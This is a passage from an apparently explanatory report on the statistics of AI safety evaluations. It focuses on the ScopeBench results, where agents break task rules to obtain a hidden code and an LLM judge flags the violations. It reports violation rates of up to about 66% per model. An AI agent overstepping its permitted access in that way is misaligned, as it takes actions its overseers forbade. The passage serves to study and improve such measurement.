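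There is evidence that developers select among results. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score. The variants were different models, so some of the winner's lead may have been real, but the best of 27 noisy scores is still likely to be too high. A developer could address this by stating how many variants and settings it tried.

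### Three rates from the same runs

*ScopeBench* publishes enough detail for a reader to see how the judge changes the result. The share of runs in which the agent submitted the hidden code is a lower bound on the violation rate. The researchers then add the runs that the judge flagged, which gives a raw rate, and finally correct the judge's part for its measured errors. They express the last two as adherence, the share of runs without a violation. Subtracting from 100% gives these violation rates, with 95% intervals:

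| Model | Proved by the code | Raw rate | Error-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% (18.3–42.8) | 22.6% (9.2–36.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% (52.2–78.3) | 61.9% (47.0–76.0) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4% | 24.4% (13.3–36.7) | 16.5% (4.4–30.2) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% (7.2–20.6) | 4.4% (0.6–13.3) |

The lower bound needs no judge, but it misses many violations because a weak agent can break the rules and still fail to find the code. Nemotron and Trinity have the same lower bound, although Nemotron's raw rate is almost twice Trinity's. The bound also assumes that no task has a permitted route to the code. The researchers review each task for such routes but acknowledge that this isn't a formal proof.

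In 46 runs the code appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools, but the agent never submitted it. These runs are also certain violations, and counting them would raise the proven total across all eight models from 227 to 273 of 1,440 runs. They can be used to check the judge without human labels. The judge flagged all 46, which puts the lower Wilson limit on its sensitivity to this kind of violation at 92%. Agents that touched a forbidden system without finding the code may be harder to catch.

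Trinity's adjusted rate shows a weakness of the correction. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 runs in which Trinity did not submit the code, or 9.3%. Its estimated false positive rate is 9.5%, so the corrected share is slightly negative, and the formula replaces it with zero. The adjusted rate therefore treats all 16 flags as false alarms. But in the audit of flagged runs from all eight models, an expert confirmed 72% of the flags. If that percentage applied to Trinity, 11 or 12 of the 16 would be real and its violation rate would be about 11%. The percentage is probably lower for a model with few violations, but the false positive rate may not apply to Trinity either. Having people label the 16 runs would show how many flags are real.

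### Filling in a budget from published figures

The information given with Opus 4.8's adjusted rate, 22.6%, is enough to fill in part of an uncertainty budget with the same lines as the worked example.

| Line | What *ScopeBench* publishes | Standard uncertainty of the adjusted rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tasks and runs | Interval from resampling the 30 tasks | 6.9 |
| False positive rate | 14 of 50 audited flags were wrong | 1.7 |
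| Sensitivity | No violations in 50 audited passes | Upper limit only |
| Transfer to this model | One pair of error rates for eight models | Blank |
| Reference labels | One expert labelled the audit | Blank |

The interval for the raw rate implies a standard uncertainty of 6.25 points, and the correction multiplies this by 1.1. The researchers resampled whole tasks to account for each task appearing six times, in two phrasings with three runs each. If they had treated the 180 runs as independent, the raw-rate uncertainty would have been only 3.4 points.

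The 14 errors among 50 flags give the false positive rate a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, which moves the adjusted rate by 1.7 points. Combining this with the sampling uncertainty gives a standard uncertainty of 7.1 points, or ± 13.9 at 95%. The published interval extends 13.4 points below the estimate and 14.2 above it, so these two sources account for nearly all of its width.

For the sensitivity, the audit gives only the earlier upper limit of 7.1% on the share of passed runs that are violations. The judge passed 126 of Opus 4.8's runs, so it could have missed up to about nine violations, which would change the rate by 5 percentage points. Including this limit in the same sum as standard deviations would require an assumption about how likely the values below it are.

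The last two lines of the budget stay blank. The audit covered every family of agents but only 100 runs, or about 12 per model, and the paper doesn't report error rates for each model. There is some evidence of disagreement over the reference labels, since the five annotators of the earlier calibration set were unanimous on only 68 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.64. But these figures can't be used to estimate how much the violation rate would change if a different expert had labelled the audit, which would require a second expert's labels on the same runs.

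As in the worked example, the choice of judge needs no separate line in the uncertainty budget. The tasks limit what the rate means, because all 30 involve web application security and none can be completed without breaking the rules. The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on what the rates would be if agents had a permitted route.

Because the researchers released the records of all 2,160 runs, outsiders could fill in the missing lines of the uncertainty budget. The judge flagged 37 of Opus 4.8's runs, and the code proves the violation in six of them. Labelling the other 31 would replace the borrowed false positive rate with a direct check, and a second annotator could label the same runs to measure disagreement. A reader can fill in only the sampling line for the Fable 5.1 harmlessness rate, and must assume what the ± means to do so.

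### Guidance on reporting

The main US guidance on running and reporting such tests, NIST AI 800-2, began as a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for AI testing. NIST announced it on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with public comments open until March 31. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

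Adopting the draft's practices is voluntary. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it may not apply to a red-teaming result. The center expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked commenters to identify which of the draft's practices were already established. A developer that leaves out an item is therefore not necessarily departing from an established norm. Two related documents discussed earlier are NIST AI 800-3, which covers intervals, and the International Network's guidance, which covers checking judges.

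Social scientists have a more detailed checklist, GUIDE-LLM, with 14 items for studies that use language models. Eighty experts agreed on it through repeated rounds of consultation. Messing followed it and published the full model identifiers, settings and prompt texts. Publishing the same details for a safety rate would let others rerun the judge, but they would still need human labels to find its errors.

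Some developers also have legal or quasi-legal duties. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A framework for systemic risk may not cover every figure in a system card, such as the rate at which a model gives too much detail about drug use.

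### Reasons for reporting less

Cost is the most practical objection. Checking a judge against people takes skilled labour, especially for long records of an agent's actions, and developers release models every few weeks. But developers already have much of the missing information, including how many prompts they sent, which model graded the responses and how they calculated the ±, so cost is a poor reason to leave it out. Extra verdicts from judges are cheap. Messing puts the cost of all 50,760 safety verdicts at about $12, and *ScopeBench*'s judge, which searches whole records, cost an average of 23 cents per attempt. Human labels remain expensive, which is a good reason to keep an audit small, but a small audit can still be useful. One expert labelling 100 runs was enough to show that more than a quarter of *ScopeBench*'s flags were wrong.

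A developer may also care less about the exact rate than about whether the new model is safer than the last. A judge's strictness cancels out in that comparison only if the models produce borderline responses about equally often. Anthropic's recent results suggest that they may not, because Opus 5.5, like Fable 5.1, scored below Opus 5 mainly on illegal substances. Having people label a sample of each model's flagged responses would help show whether the newer models give dangerous help more often or just give more harm-reduction advice.

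The usual formula breaks down for rates near zero. Anthropic gives no ± for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, such as Fable 5.1's refusal rate on benign requests without a system prompt. The Wilson interval would work, but calculating it requires the number of responses. For single requests about child safety, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.90% ± 0.15 points, which implies about 1,700 responses by the usual formula, while the ± for Claude Sonnet 5 implies about 7,700. Opus 5 scored 100% on these requests, which would rule out harmful rates above 0.2% if it gave 1,700 responses, or above 0.05% if it gave 7,700.

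The most serious objection, raised against the worked example, is that guesses give a budget false precision. But a rate printed as 94.67% already looks precise, and leaving out the judge's errors makes it look more so. Developers can avoid inventing numbers by reporting the budget lines they have measured and marking the others as not assessed. *ScopeBench* partly does this by keeping the proven, raw and adjusted rates in separate columns. Readers who distrust the correction can use the raw rate, and those who distrust the judge can use the lower bound.
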